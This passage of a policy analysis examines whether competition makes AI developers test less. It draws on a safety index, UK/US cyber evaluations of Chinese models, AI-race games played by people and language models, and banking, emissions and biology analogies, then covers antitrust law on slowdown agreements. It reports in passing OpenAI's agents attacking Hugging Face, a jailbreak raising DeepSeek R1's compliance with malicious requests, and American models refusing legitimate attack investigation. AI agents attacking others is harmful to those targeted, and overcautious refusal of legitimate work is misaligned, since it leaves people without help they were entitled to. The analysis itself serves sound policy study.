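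Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos four months earlier, but it could keep control of its model. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A staged release of open weights therefore delays public access but does little else.

Weaker safeguards can also attract customers. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models had refused to help. The work was legitimate, so a developer can lose honest users by making its safeguards too strict, as well as by testing for too long.

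### Grading both countries on one scale

The AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Grades are converted to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores. The table shows the overall score and the grades in three areas.

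| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

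The five American developers score 1.78 on average, and the three Chinese developers score 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic's score and xAI's is about twice the gap between those averages, and xAI scores below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

The index partly measures openness, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will get a poor grade for risk assessment. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Zhipu and Alibaba failed on risk assessment but got a C- on current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI. For current harms, the experts could look at how models performed on independent safety benchmarks. This suggests that the failing grades understate the care the two companies take. However, benchmarks of everyday harms are a poor substitute for tests of catastrophic risk, and the grades for current harms also reflect lawsuits and military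 work.

Some indicators, such as published whistleblowing policies and support for international codes, fit American companies better. The institute tried to correct for this by giving the seven experts a summary of Chinese rules, and one of them leads a safety institute in Beijing. A bigger problem is that the index omits Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax, so it cannot describe the whole Chinese market. It also closed before Zhipu's staged release.

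Government evaluators test the models themselves, so they don't have to rely on what developers disclose. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The difference is large, but R1-0528 is now an old model.

The British and American institutes jointly tested a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never gained full control, while the best models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network,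 which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

K3 still completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack, but someone with K3's weights could make far more than ten attempts.

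These results are better evidence of K3's abilities than of how its safeguards compare with American ones. The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability and did not report how the public versions would have behaved. The assessment was also preliminary and covered only cyberattacks. Both institutes belong to governments that compete with China, so other sources would be useful, although anyone with the weights can repeat much of the work.

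Concordia AI, which works in Beijing, monitors American and Chinese models on the same risk scale. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores over the year examined, while scores for cyberattack risk at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell. The American leaders' advantage therefore appears in Chinese testing too. The decline is also evidence that the Chinese developers can improve while competition remains intense. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced that an August 2026 update had found that risk scores had risen severalfold, and reported in October that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

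### Whether market structure explains the difference

In these comparisons, the three leading American developers publish more tests and have stronger safeguards than the Chinese developers. On its own, this supports the crowding argument more than the prize argument. But nine companies are a small sample, and the difference has at least four other possible explanations.

Distance from the frontier is one factor. A developer that trails the leaders may reasonably test less, because similar models have already been in use for months. Mistral, which also trails, has few rivals at home and scored lowest of all. Zhipu, by contrast, became more cautious when its model came close to matching Mythos at finding software flaws.

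Distance from the frontier cannot fully explain the lack of published tests, though. DeepSeek's paper compares V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and puts it three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 had thus reached roughly the level of Gemini 3 Pro. Google had published a risk report for that model, but DeepSeek published no comparable tests for V4, even though its weights were open.

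A shortage of chips is another possible reason, because evaluators need computing power that could otherwise train models or serve customers. Moonshot evidently had no computing power to spare in July. But Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, got the same F for risk assessment as Zhipu, as did Mistral, which is not subject to the export controls on China. A chip shortage may affect how much a developer tests, but it does not explain why a developer publishes nothing.

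Regulation is a more convincing explanation for what developers publish. Chinese law requires content tests, and the effects are visible in Chinese models. California law requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing so before it took effect, and xAI, which is subject to the same law, remains far behind both.

Developers may also believe different things about very capable AI. Brookings finds less discussion of AGI in China than in the United States, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future. Mistral's leaders have at times dismissed frontier risks. But developers can expect AGI without fearing it. DeepSeek, for example,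 pursues AGI openly and has no published safety framework. Fear may not be enough to make a developer safer either, since Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and his company scores lower than Zhipu.

Regulation and developers' beliefs together seem to explain the published record better than the number of rivals does. This conclusion is tentative, because competition might still determine how long a developer spends on tests it does not disclose.

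To isolate the effect of market structure, researchers would need to compare equally capable models, each at the time of its release, and find a change in competition that did not also affect chips, rules or beliefs. The departure of a strong Chinese developer would be one such change, if it did not free up chips for the other Chinese developers. Effective enforcement against price wars would be another. If Chinese developers then tested for longer before release, and developers elsewhere did not, the change in competition would be the likely cause.

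Changes in the other factors would also allow useful comparisons. If China made tests for frontier risks compulsory and its developers quickly began to report them, that would suggest they had not reported tests earlier because the rules didn't require it. If developers that obtained more chips did no more testing, the chip shortage would be a poor explanation for limited testing. Open weights make part of this research unusually easy, since anyone can test the safeguards of each Chinese model as it comes out, but only the developer can disclose how many weeks it spent testing the model.

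## What experiments and other industries show about rivalry and care

Researchers can study how rivalry affects care by paying people to race under controlled rules and by examining older industries where competition is easier to measure. They cannot remove a rival of OpenAI or DeepSeek to see whether the company would then test for longer. Evidence from experiments and other industries is less directly related to frontier AI than the developers' own records, but it makes causes easier to separate.

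### People playing at an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round both players chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing what the other was about to do. The rules were as follows:

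- A safe choice moves the player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.
- Two safe players earn 1 unit each in that round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If the choices differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average length is nine.
- The player who has gone furthest gets 100 units, worth £2. In a tie, each gets 50.
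- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development, multiplied by a cap.

The groups differed only in the cap, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, a winner who had been unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They found no difference, with people in both groups choosing unsafe development about 56 percent of the time after the first round. The figure was 64 percent under the 10 percent cap, which they added later. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict how they played.

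The game's extremely high contest sensitivity may be why so many people chose unsafe development whatever the cap. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even under the 90 percent cap, that round carries only a 10 percent risk, and it raises the player's expected earnings from the 59 units each player can expect when both are always safe to about 99. The cap matters much more when both players are always unsafe, since each can then expect about 61 units under the 10 percent cap but only 7 under the 90 percent cap.

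Players' choices followed their opponents' choices much more closely. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round, depending on the statistical model.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if the analysis controls for each player's first choice (p = 0.048 with that control, 0.113 without it). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates point the other way, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the analyses of opponents and race position as exploratory and warn against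 reading them as cause and effect.

The experiment cannot distinguish between the prize argument and the crowding argument, because every player had one rival and competed for the same prize. Only the player's own risk varied, and a setback hurt nobody else. The copying gives some support to the crowding argument, since a developer with many rivals is more likely to see one of them cut corners. But players in the experiment had only one opponent to copy, and someone with four careful rivals and one careless one might react quite differently.

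### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the same game, and two small OpenAI models also played versions with three, four and five companies. The table gives the share of unsafe choices in those larger races.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
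| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as rivals joined. Pham and colleagues do not attribute even these small changes to the number of rivals, because adding a company also changed the payoffs. In each round the companies divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and every safe company then loses 1 unit. If all of them play safe, each gains 1 unit with two companies in the race and a third of a unit with three, but loses 0.2 units with five. The instructions to the models also grew longer with each added company. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk cap and number of companies, and no matching races between two companies.

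The choice of model mattered far more than the number of companies. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, people 56 percent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. People also differed more from one another. Their play in those rounds covered all eleven of the common patterns the researchers identified, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

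There are good reasons not to treat this as evidence about firms. One small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was tested on whether it could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent. Larger models may do better, but they were so sensitive to instructions that a researcher could obtain almost any level of safety by changing the description of a company's executive. Describing the executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

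A model in this game also has no shareholders and no company to lose. The people playing for £2 had little to lose either, but they did have to pass a comprehension test first. Companies with valuable businesses may behave differently from both, and economists have studied this most closely in banking.

### Banks with future profits to lose

A bank can put depositors' money into sound loans or risky ones. If the risky loans succeed, the owners keep the profit, but if they fail, the bank closes and the depositors or the government's deposit insurance bear most of the loss. Owners are more careful when they expect the bank to earn good profits for years, because they would lose those profits if it failed. Economists call the value of these future profits the bank's charter value or franchise value.

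Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. He tested whether growing competition had made bank charters less valuable and so led banks to choose riskier assets and hold less capital of their own. A 1988 version of the paper describes the data, which cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) reports that Keeley linked reforms that increased competition to lower franchise values and more bank failures. It puts the losses from the American savings and loan crisis, one result of those failures, at an estimated $180 billion.

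Hellmann and colleagues worked out the theory. In their model a bank invests prudently if

extra profit from one gamble ≤ chance that the gamble fails × value of the future profits it would lose.

In an invented example, a bank holds $100 of deposits. Prudent loans earn the bank $10 a year before it pays its depositors. A gamble has an 80 percent chance of earning $14 and otherwise closes the bank. The owners value a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents today.

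1. With little competition, the bank pays depositors $4 in interest. Prudent lending earns it $6 a year, and gambling earns it 80 percent of $10, or $8 on average. The gamble adds $2.
2. The future profits from prudent lending are worth $54 today. A gamble has a 20 percent chance of losing them, an expected loss of $10.80, so the bank lends prudently.
3. With fierce competition, the bank has to pay depositors $9. Prudent lending now earns $1 a year and gambling earns $4 on average, so the gamble adds $3.
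4. The future profits are now worth only $9, and a 20 percent chance of losing them costs $1.80. The bank gambles.

The bank changes its behaviour when the interest it pays reaches $8.40. In the model, competition pushes banks past that point once a 1 percent increase in a bank's rate raises its deposits by more than about 5.25 percent.

Hellmann and colleagues conclude that a ceiling on deposit interest rates can make banks safer by protecting their profits. Limiting the number of banks has a similar effect, though each bank can still bid up the interest rate. Requiring banks to risk more of their own money can backfire, because the cost reduces the future profits that keep them careful. The general argument does not depend on deposit insurance, since an earlier version of the paper reached the same broad results without it.

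### The case that concentration makes banks riskier

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed" and argued that the theory linking competition to greater risk was fragile. They described an opposing effect, in which competition makes banks safer by making borrowing cheaper. When there are few banks, each can charge more for loans. A business that owes more interest has to take bigger risks to make a profit, so more loans fail.

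This reversal depends partly on how closely loan failures are linked. If all loans fail together, high interest rates don't protect a bank, because nobody pays them. If only some fail, the extra interest from the other borrowers helps cover the losses. In that case, more concentration can make banks either safer or riskier.

In *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) thought the evidence was mixed partly because most studies measured either risk or competition well, but not both. A version published by the International Monetary Fund tested the two theories on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. Banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, the opposite of what the charter-value theory predicts.

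The banking studies therefore do not settle whether fewer rivals make firms safer. Boyd and de Nicoló describe an effect through borrowers that can outweigh the effect of future profits, but they do not show that the latter is absent, so part of the argument about future profits still stands. The borrowers' effect also has no close equivalent in AI. Expensive models might lead businesses to spend less on supervising their AI agents, but they might equally lead businesses to use fewer agents.

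### Thin margins and a large prize

Banks differ from AI developers in what they gain by taking risks. A bank gambles with other people's money, so its gain from gambling remains large even when its margins are thin. An AI developer that waits four weeks loses four weeks of profit, so thin margins reduce both the cost of waiting and the value of staying in business.

Suppose an accident would close a developer, four more weeks of testing would lower the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent, and the developer's future is worth ten years of its current profit. A developer earning $50 million a week has a future worth $26 billion, so waiting costs it $200 million and saves it an expected $260 million. For a developer earning $5 million a week, waiting costs $20 million and saves an expected $26 million, so both developers would test.

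Now suppose there is also a prize of $1 billion, and the delay lowers each developer's chance of winning it by five percentage points, an expected loss of $50 million. Testing now costs the more profitable developer $250 million and saves it $260 million, so it still tests. Testing costs the less profitable developer $70 million and saves it only $26 million, so it releases early.

Thin margins are therefore most dangerous when a developer also hopes for a large prize. This weakens the prize argument that Chinese developers will take more care because they compete for smaller rewards. DeepSeek and Zhipu have little current profit to protect, yet both say they are pursuing AGI. If they mean it, they have more reason to hurry than an equally ambitious developer with a secure business. OpenAI may be in a similar position because of its large losses.

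A developer would have more to lose from an accident if the state guaranteed it steady profits for as long as it avoided one. If the state instead paid for the damage, it would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents, just as deposit insurance weakens banks' incentive to avoid risk.

### Emissions tests that customers want to pass

Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied a market in which customers prefer less care. In New York State, drivers take their cars to private businesses for a compulsory emissions test. The state restricts what these businesses can charge, so they cannot easily compete on price, but they can attract customers by illegally passing cars that should fail.

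The study covered 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 businesses. Businesses with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New businesses used leniency to win their first customers. These results show an association, and businesses with many competitors may differ from isolated ones in other ways. But the lost customers are good evidence that testers facing competition are lenient to keep business, since a driver can leave a strict tester only if there is another one nearby.

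The number of rivals varied in this study, and there was no large prize for the leading business, so it supports the crowding argument unusually directly. It applies to AI where customers want weaker safeguards, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, but not where customers themselves suffer from a model's failures.

The closest parallel to emissions testing may be the testing of AI models by outside evaluators. If developers could choose among many evaluators, a strict one might lose clients, as strict emissions testers do. A developer that tests its own model is in a different position because nobody pays it for a passing result.

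Most of the harm from a polluting car falls on strangers, as would most of the harm from criminal misuse of a model. But one car does very little damage, so no testing business has to fear that a single lenient decision will cause a disaster that ruins it. An AI developer might fear this, which would make it more careful than the emissions study suggests.

### Scientists who are afraid of coming second

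*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how racing affects quality in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the recognition, but a team that works longer can produce a more accurate one. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records standard measures of each structure's quality.

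Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams, which finished them faster but produced lower-quality results.

Important structures could also be harder to solve, which would lower their quality even without a race. Hill and Stein therefore looked at scientists who had less to gain from publishing first, such as those in large publicly funded programmes set up to solve many structures. If difficulty were the only cause, quality would fall with importance just as much for these scientists. It fell less, so racing probably accounts for part of the drop.

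Of the three industries, this one is the closest to the comparison between America and China. The size of the prize also affected the number of rivals, so the study supports the prize argument but does not rule out that the number of rivals had its own effect. The comparison group suggests that public funding can reduce haste, but only when the funder does not reward people for being first. Compute vouchers do not reward coming first, while South Korea's contest eliminates the lowest-scoring teams.

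A companion study by Hill and Stein, *Scooped!*, measured how much teams lost by coming second. The second team's papers were 18 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and received 20 percent fewer citations. The second team still got about 45 percent of the two teams' combined citations, so the race was far from winner-take-all. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected a larger loss than the data showed. People may therefore rush for a prize that is smaller than they think. Anthropic's growth after it held back Mythos suggests that AI developers could be making the same mistake.

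Haste does much less harm in biology, where other scientists can see a structure's quality scores and another team can solve the structure again. An AI developer's testing is harder to inspect, and open weights can't be recalled once they are released.

### Damage greater than a company can pay for

An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than any developer could pay for, and beyond that point the fear of losing future profits does not grow with the damage. Suppose again that an accident would put the developer out of business, and that four weeks of testing would cost $200 million and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. With no prize at stake, the developer tests if its future profits are worth more than $20 billion, whether the accident would do $60 billion of damage or $6 trillion.

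A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could also destroy rivals that test carefully, which makes their own testing worth less to them. A prudent bank usually survives when a rival gambles and fails, though a banking panic can bring down both. If a developer has ten rivals, each with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would close every developer, the chance that none of them does so is about 82 percent, and the value of the developer's own testing falls by about 18 percent. If the rivals together have a 50 percent chance of causing one, the value falls by half. It falls to zero in the extreme case that Tan describes, where a rival will release an equally dangerous system whenever the developer holds back.

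When risks are small, then, a company with very valuable future profits should be careful even if it has many competitors. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the start of December. One percent of that is $15 billion, many times what a four-week delay would cost in current sales. Its shareholders would seem to have an overwhelming reason to want more testing.

But that reason holds only if an accident would actually destroy the company's future. Regulators close a bank that cannot repay its depositors, but OpenAI's revenue kept rising after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Much of Anthropic's value also comes from future profits it will earn only if it keeps up with its rivals. If a four-week delay lowered its chance of earning them by one percentage point, the delay would cost shareholders as much as the testing saved them.

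## Agreements between rivals to slow down, and antitrust law

A developer loses much less by testing for an extra month if its rivals wait as well. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

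An agreement between rival AI developers to slow down can fail because its members are tempted to cheat. In the United States it may also be illegal, because antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

### Why fewer firms can keep an agreement more easily

Economists study agreements between rivals to slow down as repeated games, in which the same firms compete repeatedly and can react to what the others did earlier. Such an agreement can hold without a court to enforce it, because a firm will keep to it if it would gain less from cheating before the others notice than it would lose once they notice and start racing too.

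In a hypothetical example, developers of equal size all agree to test every model for longer. The industry earns $1 billion a month under the agreement and $600 million if everyone races, because racing costs more and causes more accidents. A firm that secretly cheats takes half of each rival's business for a month, until the others notice. Each firm values a dollar of profit next month at 90 percent of a dollar this month, and so on for later months, because the market may change.

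1. With two firms, each earns $500 million a month. A firm that cheats earns $750 million, so it gains $250 million.
2. Once both race, each earns $300 million, which is $200 million a month less than before. Those later losses are worth $1.8 billion today, so neither firm cheats.
3. With ten firms, each earns $100 million a month. A firm that cheats takes half the business of nine rivals and earns $550 million, so it gains $450 million.
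4. Once all ten race, each earns $60 million, a loss of $40 million a month. Those losses are worth $360 million today, so the firm cheats.

More generally, if the others take L months to notice, the agreement holds when

monthly gain from cheating × (1 − 0.9^L) ≤ monthly loss afterwards × 0.9^L.

| Firms | Monthly gain from cheating | Monthly loss afterwards | Longest detection time at which the agreement holds |
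|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 million | $200 million | about 5½ months |
| 5 | $400 million | $80 million | about 7 weeks |
| 10 | $450 million | $40 million | about 3½ weeks |

A firm in a crowded market can take more business from others by breaking the agreement, and it gets a smaller share of the profits that the agreement protects. Firms may still keep the agreement if they value future profits enough. With a one-month delay, the ten firms could do so if they gave each month's profit at least 92 percent of the weight of the previous month's.

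The example assumes that the market carries on after a firm cheats, so its rivals can punish it. They could no longer do so if cheating won the firm a lasting lead. A very large prize can therefore lead a firm to break an agreement even when it has only one rival. With two firms and a one-month delay, cheating costs a firm a net $1.55 billion. A firm that also saw a 5 percent chance that whoever leads will gain an advantage worth $1 trillion would cheat if doing so raised its chance of leading by slightly more than three percentage points.

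### What rivals can see of one another

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profit but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms stop.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to the risk they will take. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still. The firm would continue if the month carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, but not if the risk exceeded 3 percent. It can then stop first without falling behind, because its rival will see this, face the same calculation and stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms, since the last one still active would stop, so the second-to-last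 can stop too, and so on. Competing firms will still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, the limit can disappear. A firm that stops unnoticed gives up profit while its rival continues, so both may race until disaster strikes. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Both therefore go somewhat past the limit, and the faster the detection, the smaller this overshoot.

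Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. The firms race to disaster if trust is low, but two rational firms almost never do if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and slightly better monitoring can make matters worse by reducing what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause development and restart it. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at full speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. In an invented example, safety research moves at half the firms' full speed. Racing raises both firms' profits by 4 percent a month, while keeping pace with safety research raises them by only 2 percent. The firms still do better by keeping pace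 if racing adds a monthly risk of disaster above 2 percent.

The firms in this model race when the risk is low and pace themselves, without any formal agreement, when it is high. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, and firms may race only because each expects the other to. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing more likely, but racing can persist even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms do.

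Tan's finding that the risk of a worse catastrophe may not slow developers down depends on the assumption that a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway. In these two models, the rival can observe a developer's restraint and reciprocate, so holding back can reduce the danger.

In practice, developers are in a less favourable position, because they can see one another's released models but not unreleased ones. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals observe a capability only when a firm deploys it. A longer delay before deployment lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before rivals can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In the five-firm example, an agreement fails if cheating can stay hidden for more than about seven weeks. Anthropic, by comparison, had a finished Mythos about four months before its general release.

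### The proposals of September 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, addresses the monitoring problem first. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, sets out its three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, as government supervisors do at large banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised this.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. A model that could, say, attack software on its own would have to pass agreed alignment tests before further development or deployment. Limits could also cover the computing power used for training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI.
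3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on worldwide limits with inspections.

The first step involves no coordination between competitors, so it raises few antitrust problems. It could also shorten the time in which a developer can cheat on the second step. Evaluators would probably find limits on large training runs easier to check than limits on the internal use of models. A training run on tens of thousands of chips leads to a large electricity bill, but engineers can use an internal model to write better training code without anyone outside the company noticing.

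*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. But public support for a slower pace does not commit anyone to a particular limit, and none of the four announced a limit that would bind them jointly.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and questioned why an industry's leaders would ask for such regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

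*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. This is a more modest request than a slowdown, and it fits the models, in which firms that cannot observe one another have trouble restraining themselves even when all of them would prefer to.

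On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord sets no limit on speed, so a company can comply fully and still release every model as early as it likes. If the companies later agreed on a limit, the auditors could check whether they kept to it.

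### How American law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts judge agreements under one of two tests. Under the *per se* test, some agreements, such as those that fix prices or simply limit output, are illegal whatever their justification. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, since its members would release fewer models or release them later. The firm warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as illegal *per se*.

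Safety is a difficult defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts applying the rule of reason weigh a restraint's effects on competition, not whether competition is desirable. Developers who argue that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

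Wording and design can therefore affect whether an agreement is legal. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the developers had limited their own options by talking about slowing down. He said they could have emphasised shared safety protocols, with later releases as a side effect.

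David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He also thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them, because it allows a restriction that serves a legitimate joint project. A court would still have to accept that the slowdown was necessary for such a project, rather than being the project itself.

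Antitrust law can make agreements to cut safety testing risky, as well as agreements to extend it. Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the same division, told Clubic that a joint decision not to adopt safety measures could expose developers to charges of colluding on quality.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research projects and standard-setting under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government are liable for only actual damages, not triple. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. Four companies could use it to build a test for biological weapons risks together, but they could hardly use it to agree not to train larger models before spring.

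Companies also lack official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Trump administration opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In July the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were still working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

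Under the old guidelines, antitrust agencies would not challenge some collaborations between firms with a small share of the market. One submission to the inquiry proposed similar protection for research collaborations with up to 25 percent of the market. A threshold like this would do little to slow AI development, because most of the industry would remain free to race. An agreement that slowed the most advanced developers would have to include the companies that dominate the market, which would put it over the threshold.

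### What antitrust officials would allow

Current and former officials are sceptical of an antitrust exemption, but most accept some cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who leads the antitrust division, thought existing law could allow coordination on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

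Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that competitors who properly share technical information about cyberattacks are unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement could cover developers who warn one another about a dangerous flaw. It would be less helpful to developers who want to discuss release dates or training budgets, because they compete on those decisions. Each company may still slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

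Most of the antitrust experts on a panel run by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also rejected an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Many wanted guidance, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. The delay matters less for a planned slowdown than for a warning about an attack in progress.

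Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so competitors, customers and state governments can still bring their own cases. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress. Even a weak case can deter a cautious legal department, since a company that loses may have to pay triple damages.

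### The bill to exempt agreements to delay

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give developers much stronger protection. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presented it mainly as a defence against foreign rivals who copy American models by distillation. But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also allow companies to agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI.

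The companies would have to meet several conditions:

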